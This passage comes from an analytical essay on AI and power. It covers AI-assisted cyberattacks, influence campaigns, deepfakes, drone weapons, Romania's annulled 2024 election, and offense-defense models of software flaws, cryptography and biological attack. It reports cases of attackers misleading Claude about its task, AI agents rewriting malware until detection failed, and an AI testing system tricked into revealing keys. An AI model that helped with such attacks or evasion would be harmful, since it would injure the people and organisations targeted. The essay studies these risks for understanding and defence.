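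Critics doubt that rivals could estimate *q* well enough. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage has to happen before the leader becomes dominant, when a dangerous project may look much like an ordinary commercial one. A rival that underestimates the project will act too late, and one that overestimates it might start a war over a harmless product. The leader might also hide its work to avoid sabotage, which would make both mistakes more likely.

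These objections are strong against the claim that the balance would be stable, but weaker against the claim that rivals would respond. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its independence would have many ways to make an American bid for dominance more damaging to the United States. Permanent rule by one country therefore requires either a lead so sudden that nobody can respond in time or a rival that decides not to fight. Even if deterrence worked, it would mainly protect countries able to carry out the threat, and would do little for a country like Brazil.

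### If institutions adopt AI slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this debate exaggerates how quickly AI will change things. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by institutions. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, with people remaining in control and many jobs shifting toward supervising AI. If they are right, a company with the best model would have a valuable product but could not quickly use it to gain power over everyone else.

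On this view, institutions will change much more slowly than AI test scores, and so far they have. Governments still need a great many people, and the International AI Safety Report found in February that agents mostly complemented workers. When the Defense Department decided to stop using Claude, it took more than half a year to move most of its classified work to other suppliers, even though it had strong reasons to hurry.

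The evidence on research is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI has solved famous open problems and writes most of the code at the leading companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics and software are unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the answers. That is a fair point about the economy as a whole, but it is less reassuring about power, because an AI company could gain a great deal from automating its own research even if hospitals and law firms took decades to catch up.

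Hospitals and airlines are cautious about adopting AI because mistakes can kill people and bring lawsuits. A security service that reads dissidents' messages has much less to fear from its mistakes. AI might therefore spread slowly through the economy but fairly quickly through the unaccountable parts of a state. The surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted are consistent with this.

### What wide access does for individuals

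A more hopeful view is that cheap AI strengthens ordinary people against institutions that could always afford experts. On this view, prices should fall, downloadable models should trail the best ones by only a short time, and people should use AI for help they used to go without. The first two predictions have held up well. The third also seems right, since around a billion people use OpenAI's products, but wide use doesn't show that these people have gained power relative to anyone else.

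Suppose a day of expert work costs $1,000 from a person and $1 from AI. A tenant with $10 could not afford even one day before and can now afford ten. A property company with $100,000 could afford 100 days and can now afford 100,000. If the tenant wants to know whether an eviction notice is valid, one day may be enough, however many the company can afford. But if both try to influence a housing bill by sending legislators detailed submissions, the company can produce 10,000 times as many.

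Wide access therefore helps most where a person needs a good enough answer, and least in contests where the side with more wins. Courts and elections can limit the advantage of size, for instance by capping the length of submissions or the amount that campaigns may spend. (Wide access also helps people who want to do harm, which is a separate reason to restrict some capabilities.)

### When a company's wealth becomes political power

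A company can be very rich and still have to obey the law. Its wealth becomes political power when it can get the public decisions it wants despite opposition. It might do this by funding politicians, supplying something the government can't quickly replace, or threatening to invest elsewhere.

Chip exports provide examples of both outcomes. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips around the world. The chip industry and some US allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The industry's economic weight seems to have given it political power in this case, though the new administration may have disliked the rule anyway. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the industry still lost a good deal because the new rule also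 restricted sales chipmakers wanted to make.

A government can overrule a company most easily when it has legal authority over the company, can reach its staff and equipment, and has another supplier. The US government had all three advantages in its dispute with Anthropic. It would have less freedom to overrule a company whose models were a year ahead of everyone else's and ran US military networks. A few cloud companies could also restrict OpenAI and Anthropic without any government decision, because both developers depend on them for nearly all their chips.

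Most governments have much less power over American AI companies than Washington does. Malaysia can tax such a company's local sales or ban its products but, unlike Washington, it can't order the company to change a model that its engineers train in California. A company that is too weak to defy its own government may still be able to defy most others, and its home government can use the company's influence over them for its own purposes.

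## What malicious use has done since 2018

When Brundage and colleagues published their report in 2018, the only publicly known uses of AI to attack computers were experiments by security researchers. The group expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and larger, enable new kinds, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. Their five-year horizon has passed, as has most of the five to ten years that co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. Most of what they expected has happened, at least in part, but it is much easier to show that attackers used AI than that AI made the harm worse.

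### Cheaper and larger attacks

Attackers once had to choose between hitting many targets crudely and hitting a few well, because a careful attack took a lot of skilled labor. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that AI would weaken this tradeoff, and it has. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but it was still uncertain whether AI had made such attacks more frequent or severe overall.

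In the best-known case, from September 2025, a group probably linked to China used Claude Code, a programming tool, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to the International AI Safety Report. People stepped in only at critical decisions. They also had to mislead the model about what it was doing, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Only some of the break-ins succeeded, as The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) notes, so the number of targets overstates the damage.

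A second espionage case did more visible damage. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole a drone's vision software, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected the operation's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

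One person can now run a campaign of a similar size. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organizations, and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then built a service that let anyone search by name for people connected with a particular political movement. This directly harms the people listed, and it might also have a political effect if it scares them out of joining or donating to a party, though nobody seems to have measured that effect.

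### New attacks and the problem of tracing them

The 2018 group also expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. A Russian-speaking criminal did this by tricking an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its access keys. The criminal used the keys to run further attacks at the vendor's expense, and tried unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days.

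Such cases are still unusual. Most of the attacks that Anthropic describes relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and fraudulent messages, and none depended on an entirely new technique. The forecast of new kinds of attack has therefore come true only in part, and AI has mostly changed how much labor the old kinds require.

The forecast that attacks would be harder to trace has proved partly right. Investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. But attackers who use a company's model leave records with that company. Anthropic, for example, identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Investigators would not have these records if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

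### Tailored fraud and convincing forgeries

Fraudulent messages work better when the sender has researched the victim, but the research takes time. The 2018 group expected AI to do this research for large numbers of victims, and thought an attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. Both expectations were sound. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to impersonate executives and relatives, and the International AI Safety Report mentions executives who authorized transfers of millions. In an espionage case, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect. The operator, apparently working for the Chinese government, offered them money for information about Uyghur fighters.

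The forecast of tailored fraud has come true, but nobody knows how much such fraud costs or how much of the world's fraud now involves AI. There is little systematic data, and victims are often too embarrassed to report what happened.

Forgeries have become as convincing as the group feared. In one study that the International AI Safety Report cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. In another study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7 percent to only 21.6 percent.

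The political examples in the 2018 report involved fabricated videos of state leaders, but most of the documented victims of deepfakes have been private individuals, especially women and girls. One study estimated that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Such images may have a political effect that studies of elections would miss, because some people make them to drive women out of politics or journalism.

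### Automated influence campaigns

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but it has helped less with finding an audience. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with different political slants for different countries. Few real people seem to have reacted to most of the articles.

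Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them on a six-step scale of how far their content spread. Four reached only the first or second step, meaning there was no sign that the content spread beyond the operations' own accounts and websites. Three reached the third step, and one reached the fourth.

The operation that spread furthest was in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into daily material for a radio station. Investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied the topics and the political line, and Claude wrote scripts, staff contracts and rules for scoring employees' articles. Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led the security forces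 to act against them. The campaign's large potential audience came from its FM transmitter, which it would have had without AI.

This fits the persuasion experiments, in which the main obstacle was getting people to listen. The International AI Safety Report found little evidence that people widely shared AI-generated material from influence operations. Only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, though better forgeries may be harder to classify. Governments, parties and companies run automated influence campaigns, as Brundage and colleagues expected, but there is little evidence so far that these campaigns change many minds.

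### Drones and authoritarian states

The evidence on drones is the thinnest. The 2018 report described scenarios in which one attacker controlled a large swarm, drones recognized their victims' faces, and hackers crashed fleets of self-driving cars. Extremists were already attaching explosives to cheap drones at the time, so a drone attack today would confirm the forecast only if AI did something that a human pilot could not.

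Several groups have tried to build weapons of this kind. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and on real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that they used it in an attack. In Yemen, a group used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group was asking Claude for an explanation within hours. These cases show that people without large engineering teams are attempting such work, but they don't yet show that those people can complete it.

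Authoritarian states have used AI against their critics much as the 2018 group predicted. The evidence for this, from China's police purchases, is better than the evidence for most of the group's other forecasts. The group may have overestimated how many people a government would need. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on every mobile network in the country.

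### Why the cases are hard to count

AI developers, police forces and researchers can report only the cases they detect. An AI company can see an operation being planned on its own model, but it usually can't see what happens once the operation begins, and it can't see people who use other models. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the proportions among them are weak evidence of how AI is misused in general.

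The companies also have their own interests. When Anthropic published its September report, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over concerns about how responsibly AI companies were behaving, according to the American broadcaster WDBO. A company in that position has reasons both to appear vigilant and to avoid making its product look dangerous. These interests don't make the cases false, and outside investigators helped with some of them, but outsiders can't check most of the details.

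A rise in reported cases may only mean that people are looking harder. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 AI-assisted frauds every year, and investigators detect 5 percent of them one year and 15 percent the next. Known cases would triple from 50 to 150, even though the amount of fraud hadn't changed.

It is even harder to measure how much of the harm is due to AI. If criminals take $100 million from people with cloned voices, but would have taken $70 million from them with ordinary phone calls, AI is responsible for $30 million of the loss. The $70 million is a guess, because police reports can't record what would have happened without AI. Using AI also doesn't determine how serious an attack is. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

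Finally, investigators count attempts more often than effects. The September report describes an operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operators used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. The report's overview describes the testimony as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study Anthropic says it can't confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience. Even proof of delivery wouldn't show whether the testimony changed any government's position.

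### Romania's annulled election

*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) observes that AI has entered almost every part of election campaigns, but that doesn't mean AI has decided any elections. If malicious use of AI has changed who governs a country, the most likely example is Romania's 2024 presidential election.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few people had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election on November 24 with nearly 23 percent of the vote. On December 2, the Constitutional Court declined to annul the first round, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024). On December 6, it annulled the whole election, after nearly 48,000 people had already voted in the second round, according to University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next*. Nicușor Dan won the new election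 in May 2025, with Georgescu off the ballot. The annulment therefore probably changed who became president, but it is much less clear whether AI did.

The court found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", according to *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025). It also objected that his online advertising was not labeled as advertising and that he had reported a campaign budget of zero. In *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights summarizes the finding about AI without endorsing it.

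The early evidence was mostly about methods other than generative AI. Romanian intelligence files described more than 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* adds that software ran some of them and people ran others. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), which summarized the evidence, lists fake accounts, influencers who hid that they were campaigning, and gifts sent during livestreams, but not AI-generated content. TikTok later removed a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and AUR, a far-right party. According to VSquare, an investigative news site, the accounts had 70,800 followers in total, an average of fewer than three each. They might still have influenced voters by making TikTok's algorithm recommend Georgescu's videos to other people,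 which simple software can do without generative AI.

Evidence of a Russian operation that used AI has grown stronger since then. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) also quotes Florența on a surge of AI-made messages meant to create tension. According to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*, the operation allegedly used more than 2,000 Facebook pages, AI-generated content, and copies of trusted news sites. But neither the prosecutors nor the court showed how the operation affected the vote.

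The online campaign would have needed a substantial effect to put Georgescu into the second round. He won 23 percent of the vote and the third-place candidate won about 19 percent, so he could have lost nearly 4 percentage points, or about one in six of his voters, and still have qualified if those voters had stayed at home or chosen minor candidates. An online campaign might have won over that many voters, but anger about inequality and corruption might have done so too. Elena Lasconi, who came second, also ran against the political establishment, which suggests that many voters wanted an outsider for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

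The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Without reviewing the Romanian decision itself, it said that outside influence justifies annulling an election only if it significantly affected the result, as JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) reports. It also said that courts shouldn't rely solely on classified information, according to the Romanian news site G4Media. Romania's court doesn't seem to have met the first requirement. Its defenders could reply that nobody could have proved an effect on millions of voters in the two weeks between rounds, and that waiting might have allowed a hostile state to choose the president.

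The official explanation has since moved further from AI. On November 27, 2026, President Dan said that undeclared campaign spending was the reason for the annulment, as Popescu (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan*. He then clarified that the decision was not based directly on Russian interference, but that Russia had tried to manipulate the election, according to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026). In July, prosecutors opened a criminal case into the annulment after receiving 600 complaints about it, as Marin (2026) reports in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*.

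On this evidence, illegal campaigning probably helped change who governs Romania, because it led a court to cancel the election. AI was part of the online operation, but nobody has shown that the operation would have failed without it.

The dispute has also damaged trust, whatever part AI played in it. In a poll soon after the annulment, 62 percent of respondents said it was a bad decision. Trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35 percent in July 2025 to about 28 percent in January 2026. In another poll that month, Georgescu was the most trusted politician in the country. Tax increases and spending cuts probably also contributed to the fall in trust in the presidency.

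### How much eight years can show

AI agents that could carry out most of an attack first appeared in recorded attacks in 2025, so there is little more than a year of experience with them. Even this short record shows that methods spread quickly. Within a year of the first reported espionage campaign run mostly by AI, Anthropic had found criminals, activists and other states' spies working in much the same way, some of them with tools that anyone could download.

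The record since 2018 is not enough to rule out rare but serious events. Suppose researchers had closely examined 100 national elections from that period and found that AI had decided none of them. If AI actually had a 3 percent chance of deciding each election, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of finding no cases (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, AI would decide about three of the next hundred elections. The real evidence is weaker, because nobody has examined that many elections so closely, and most elections since 2018 took place when AI was much less capable.

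The attackers also mostly lacked the best AI, since only one case in the September report, a case of illicit copying, involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Open-weight models are only months behind, so attackers may soon be able to download models as capable as Anthropic's best, and no company will be able to cut off their access.

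## Whether attackers or defenders gain in the long run

If attackers can soon download models as capable as Anthropic's best, so can defenders. An AI system that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to an engineer who wants to fix the flaw as to a thief who wants to exploit it. Whether attackers or defenders gain depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or withstanding an attack.

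### What the balance measures

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for ground wars as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent $1 million and an attacker needs to spend $3 million to win, the ratio is 3 to 1, which favors defense.

The balance between attack and defense differs between domains because protection costs more in some than in others. An engineer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to a million computers for almost nothing, but nurses have to vaccinate people one at a time, and each interceptor missile works only once. Asking whether AI favors attack in general therefore makes little sense. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) says that a balance exists only for a particular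 objective, form of conflict and set of opponents.

They also point out that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader will go around the wall, and the money is mostly wasted. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader may be worse off, even with twice the army. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

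### The 2018 forecast

Brundage and colleagues offered several hypotheses about whether attackers or defenders would gain in what they called the "medium-term equilibrium." They meant a period, at least five years after they wrote, when malicious uses of AI and defenses against them would both be common but neither would work without people. This describes 2026 fairly well, since AI agents do most of the work in some attacks while people still choose the targets.

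Defenses will probably prevail where the solution is clear, needs little new coordination and suits the interests of whoever has to adopt it. Spam filters meet all three conditions. An email company knows how to build one, can install it for every user without asking anyone else, and may lose customers if it doesn't. Protecting personal data often fails the last condition, because a company that loses people's records suffers only part of the harm, and the people affected can't fix its computers themselves. Brundage and colleagues thought regulation might be necessary in such cases.

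They expected people to be much harder to protect from manipulation than machines from intrusion. One reason is that engineers can copy a repair from one machine to another, while each person has to learn to recognize a fraud, and the next one may look different. People also can't ignore every message from a stranger, since many are honest. Even security experts can fall for a well-researched message.

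The group expected any balance to be short-lived, because there are so many points to attack and the technology keeps changing. Governments would weaponize whatever proved hardest to defend against. If attackers also remained difficult to identify and punish, the result might be a steady stream of small and medium-sized attacks that gradually destroyed trust.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

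Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled the search for software flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and for each unit of effort, each side has a 0.1 probability of finding any particular flaw it hasn't already found. After *E* units, a side has missed a given flaw with probability 0.9^*E*. A flaw does harm only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. If both sides make the same effort, the expected number of harmful flaws is

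100 × (1 − 0.9^*E*) × 0.9^*E*.

With one unit of effort each, the attacker finds 10 flaws on average and the defender misses 9 of them, so those 9 are harmful. With seven units each, each side finds about 52, but the defender misses about 25 of the attacker's. With thirty units each, the attacker finds about 96 and the defender misses only about 4 of them. Better tools for both sides could therefore make software less safe for some time and then much safer, even if neither side ever got ahead of the other.

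Garfinkel and Dafoe use a slightly different formula, in which discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws remain, but they found that diminishing returns didn't change the basic pattern. The pattern depends mainly on defenders being safe at any point they have fully covered and eventually being able to cover every point.

Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws more often than in the model, particularly if they use similar AI. This would help defenders, because a flaw that both sides find does no harm in the model. But the model includes no new flaws, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

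### What slow repair does to the result

The calculation above assumes that defenders repair every flaw as soon as they find it. Suppose instead that they repair only some of them before an attacker can strike. The expected number of harmful flaws is then as follows:

| Effort by each side | Defenders repair all they find | They repair 80% in time | They repair 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9 | 9 | 10 |
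| 7 units | 25 | 30 | 39 |
| 30 units | 4 | 22 | 50 |

If defenders repair 80 percent in time, more effort eventually helps them, but even a perfect search leaves 20 harmful flaws. If they repair half or less, finding more flaws always helps the attacker more, so the number of harmful flaws never falls, however good the tools become.

The share of flaws that defenders repair in time may also fall as they find more. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue handled by teams with limited capacity, and concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough to protect an organization. Suppose a team learns of 100 flaws a month and can repair 80, so its backlog grows by 20 a month. If AI doubles both numbers, the backlog grows by 40 a month, even though repair has sped up as much as discovery. But if the team could already repair 120 a month, the same doubling would help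 it clear any backlog twice as fast. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) likewise treats AI as an amplifier and concludes that the outcome depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and repair.

### Flaws and repairs in 2026

AI has greatly increased the discovery of software flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) adds that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that attackers have exploited a steady share of the flaws, about 1.4 percent.

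Even at a steady share of 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, about twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total. Researchers at Google, who count far fewer exploited flaws, also found an increase. They counted 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about two thirds more per month.

The share could also rise as this year's flaws get older, because some that nobody had exploited by November may be exploited later. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. The catalogue only began in 2021 and includes many older flaws, so the median probably overstates the usual delay.

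Repair has been much slower than discovery, at least in public. Through Project Glasswing, its program for sharing Mythos, Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in November the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Only about 4 percent of these flaws had a recorded repair. VulnCheck (2026) calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* that total findings grew by almost 12,000 in two months, while repairs grew by 15.

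The ledger understates the project's results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and repair quietly. VulnCheck counts 442 published flaws that Anthropic helped to find, about twice the number of repairs in the ledger. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4 percent. AI may be finding many flaws that attackers don't want to use. If so, a long list of unrepaired flaws is less alarming than it looks.

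The bottleneck for defenders is still the time people need to review and repair flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had been able to review only about 6,000. Software maintainers are also short of time, and checking false reports leaves them less of it for repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and assessed 34 of them. He found that 19 were not security flaws, 6 were minor and the rest needed more work.

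AI can also repair flaws, but so far it seems less reliable at this than at finding them. In a DARPA contest, one AI system identified 77 percent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 percent, or about four out of five of those it found. Real flaws can be harder to repair. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated ones in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Both models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program's behavior unchanged. Newer models may do better, but someone who knows the program still has to check their work.

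A repair doesn't protect users until they install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to exploit, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Attackers can be much faster. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, Google saw one group exploiting it within four days after the flaw was published, and five more by the end of the week. In the model, a flaw does no harm once the defender finds it, but here attackers may have learned of the flaw through the defender's discovery, while many users were still unprotected.

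Open-weight models trail the best models in hacking by four to seven months, so developers can give defenders a head start of that length by giving them the best models first. If organizations continued to repair flaws at the rate Moody's found, about 38 percent of flaws would remain after four months and 18 percent after seven. The head start is therefore useful but too short for slow organizations, and some of it must be spent confirming flaws and writing repairs.

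Direct contests between AI attackers and defenders are somewhat more encouraging. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 such contests, in which defending agents repaired 54 percent of flaws and attacking agents gained initial access 28 percent of the time. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium, although 23 contests are too few to establish that the two sides are equal. Real attackers also have to complete several steps undetected. If defenders have a 20 percent chance of detecting each of five steps, an attacker completes all five undetected only about a third of the time.

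On balance, the evidence suggests that large software companies may be nearing the point where finding more flaws helps them, while many of their customers and most volunteer projects are not close to it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

### Proofs that rule out flaws

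Defenders can avoid much of the queue by preventing whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one by one. A machine-checked security proof establishes mathematically that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. In the earlier example, if proofs ruled out half of the 100 flaws, the number of harmful ones at seven units of effort would fall from 25 to about 12, with no reports to review and no wait for repairs. Such proofs are probably the best reason to expect defenders to gain in the long run, because attackers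 have nothing comparable and can't find a flaw that doesn't exist, however much they search.

But a proof covers only the specified properties, under stated assumptions. One of the new proofs, for example, covers single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size. Far more than 123 libraries are in use, and a proof doesn't help against the stolen passwords and fraudulent messages that many recorded attacks relied on.

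### The weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are in the mathematics rather than in any one program. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses had always existed, were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Those standards are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The defense therefore already exists, but its effect depends on how quickly everyone adopts it.

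The two companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations with valuable data to finish their most urgent work by January 1, 2031, and has not brought that date forward, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026). An organization that meets the British deadline could be exposed for three and a half years longer than the companies that found the problem.

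Even a quick move to new encryption standards can't protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency warned on December 2 that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital needs to keep its records secret for ten years and takes four years to adopt the new standards. A record it sends just before the change will be safe only if attackers need more than fourteen years from now to break the old encryption. Adopting the standards in six months would reduce this to ten and a half years, which is still a long time when AI is improving so quickly.

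Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how close anyone else is to the same discovery. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. This is more plausible because the two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

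The episode illustrates the short-lived balance that Brundage and colleagues predicted. Defenders had relied on this cryptography for years, then had to plan its replacement in a hurry. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) says cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to. Organizations may therefore do better to design systems whose encryption is easy to replace than to trust the next standard to last. But defenders also made the discovery first, as far as is publicly known, and had a replacement ready.

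### Biological attack

Defenders can sometimes repair a software flaw in days. After a biological attack, identifying the pathogen would not by itself protect anyone, because people would still have to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine or treatment. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization, which was exceptionally fast. In the earlier table's terms, defenders would repair almost nothing in time during those months.

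Even a short delay can make an outbreak much larger. If cases double every week, they grow sixteenfold in four weeks, so a vaccine that protected everyone after eight weeks instead of twelve would limit the outbreak to about a sixteenth of the size. AI could shorten the design stage, but making the vaccine and giving it to people would still take time.

Defenders can do more before an attack. Clean indoor air, stockpiled masks and early detection help against many different pathogens, so defenders don't have to guess which one an attacker will use. Restricting access to dangerous capabilities is also more valuable in biology than in computer security, where restrictions slow down the people fixing flaws. Bengio and colleagues note that some products for biological research are available only to vetted organizations. It is hard to say who has the advantage overall, because an attacker needs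 materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and there is little experience to learn from.

### Drones and missiles

With drones and missiles, the cost of each shot matters more than who discovers what. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of missile defense, in which the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor stops its target, and *Q* the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose *P* is 0.8, *Q* is 1 and there is one interceptor for each missile. Then 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. Larger numbers on both sides simply help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with enough interceptors to change this, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

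Defensive drones might eventually let a defender cover every approach to a target, because they could hover around it, coordinate closely and stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

A defense also has to be affordable. Suppose an attacking drone costs $1,000, and an interceptor costs $50,000 and works 80 percent of the time. Stopping one drone costs $62,500 on average, so an attacker who spends $1 million on a thousand drones forces the defender to spend $62.5 million. That may be worth paying to protect a warship, but not every electricity substation in the country. A $500 interceptor that worked half the time would cut the defender's average cost to $1,000 per drone, the same as the attacker's. Making interceptors cheaper could therefore matter more than making them more accurate.

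### Deception

Deception fits the model worst, because there is no fixed list of human weaknesses to find and repair. Attackers can also offset better defenses by contacting more people. Suppose a fraudster contacts a million people and deceives one in a thousand. If a public campaign makes everyone half as likely to be deceived, the number of victims drops from 1,000 to 500, but the fraudster can bring it back to 1,000 by contacting another million people. With AI, the extra messages cost very little, while the campaign has to reach everybody.

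A better defense is one that doesn't depend on people recognizing the deception. A bank that confirms every large transfer by calling the customer's registered number doesn't need its staff to detect a cloned voice. Brundage and colleagues similarly thought a general way to authenticate recordings would be more useful than separate tools for detecting fake photographs, videos and audio. These methods work well for payments and evidence but do much less against propaganda, which can mislead people with true facts and genuine footage.

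### Who remains exposed

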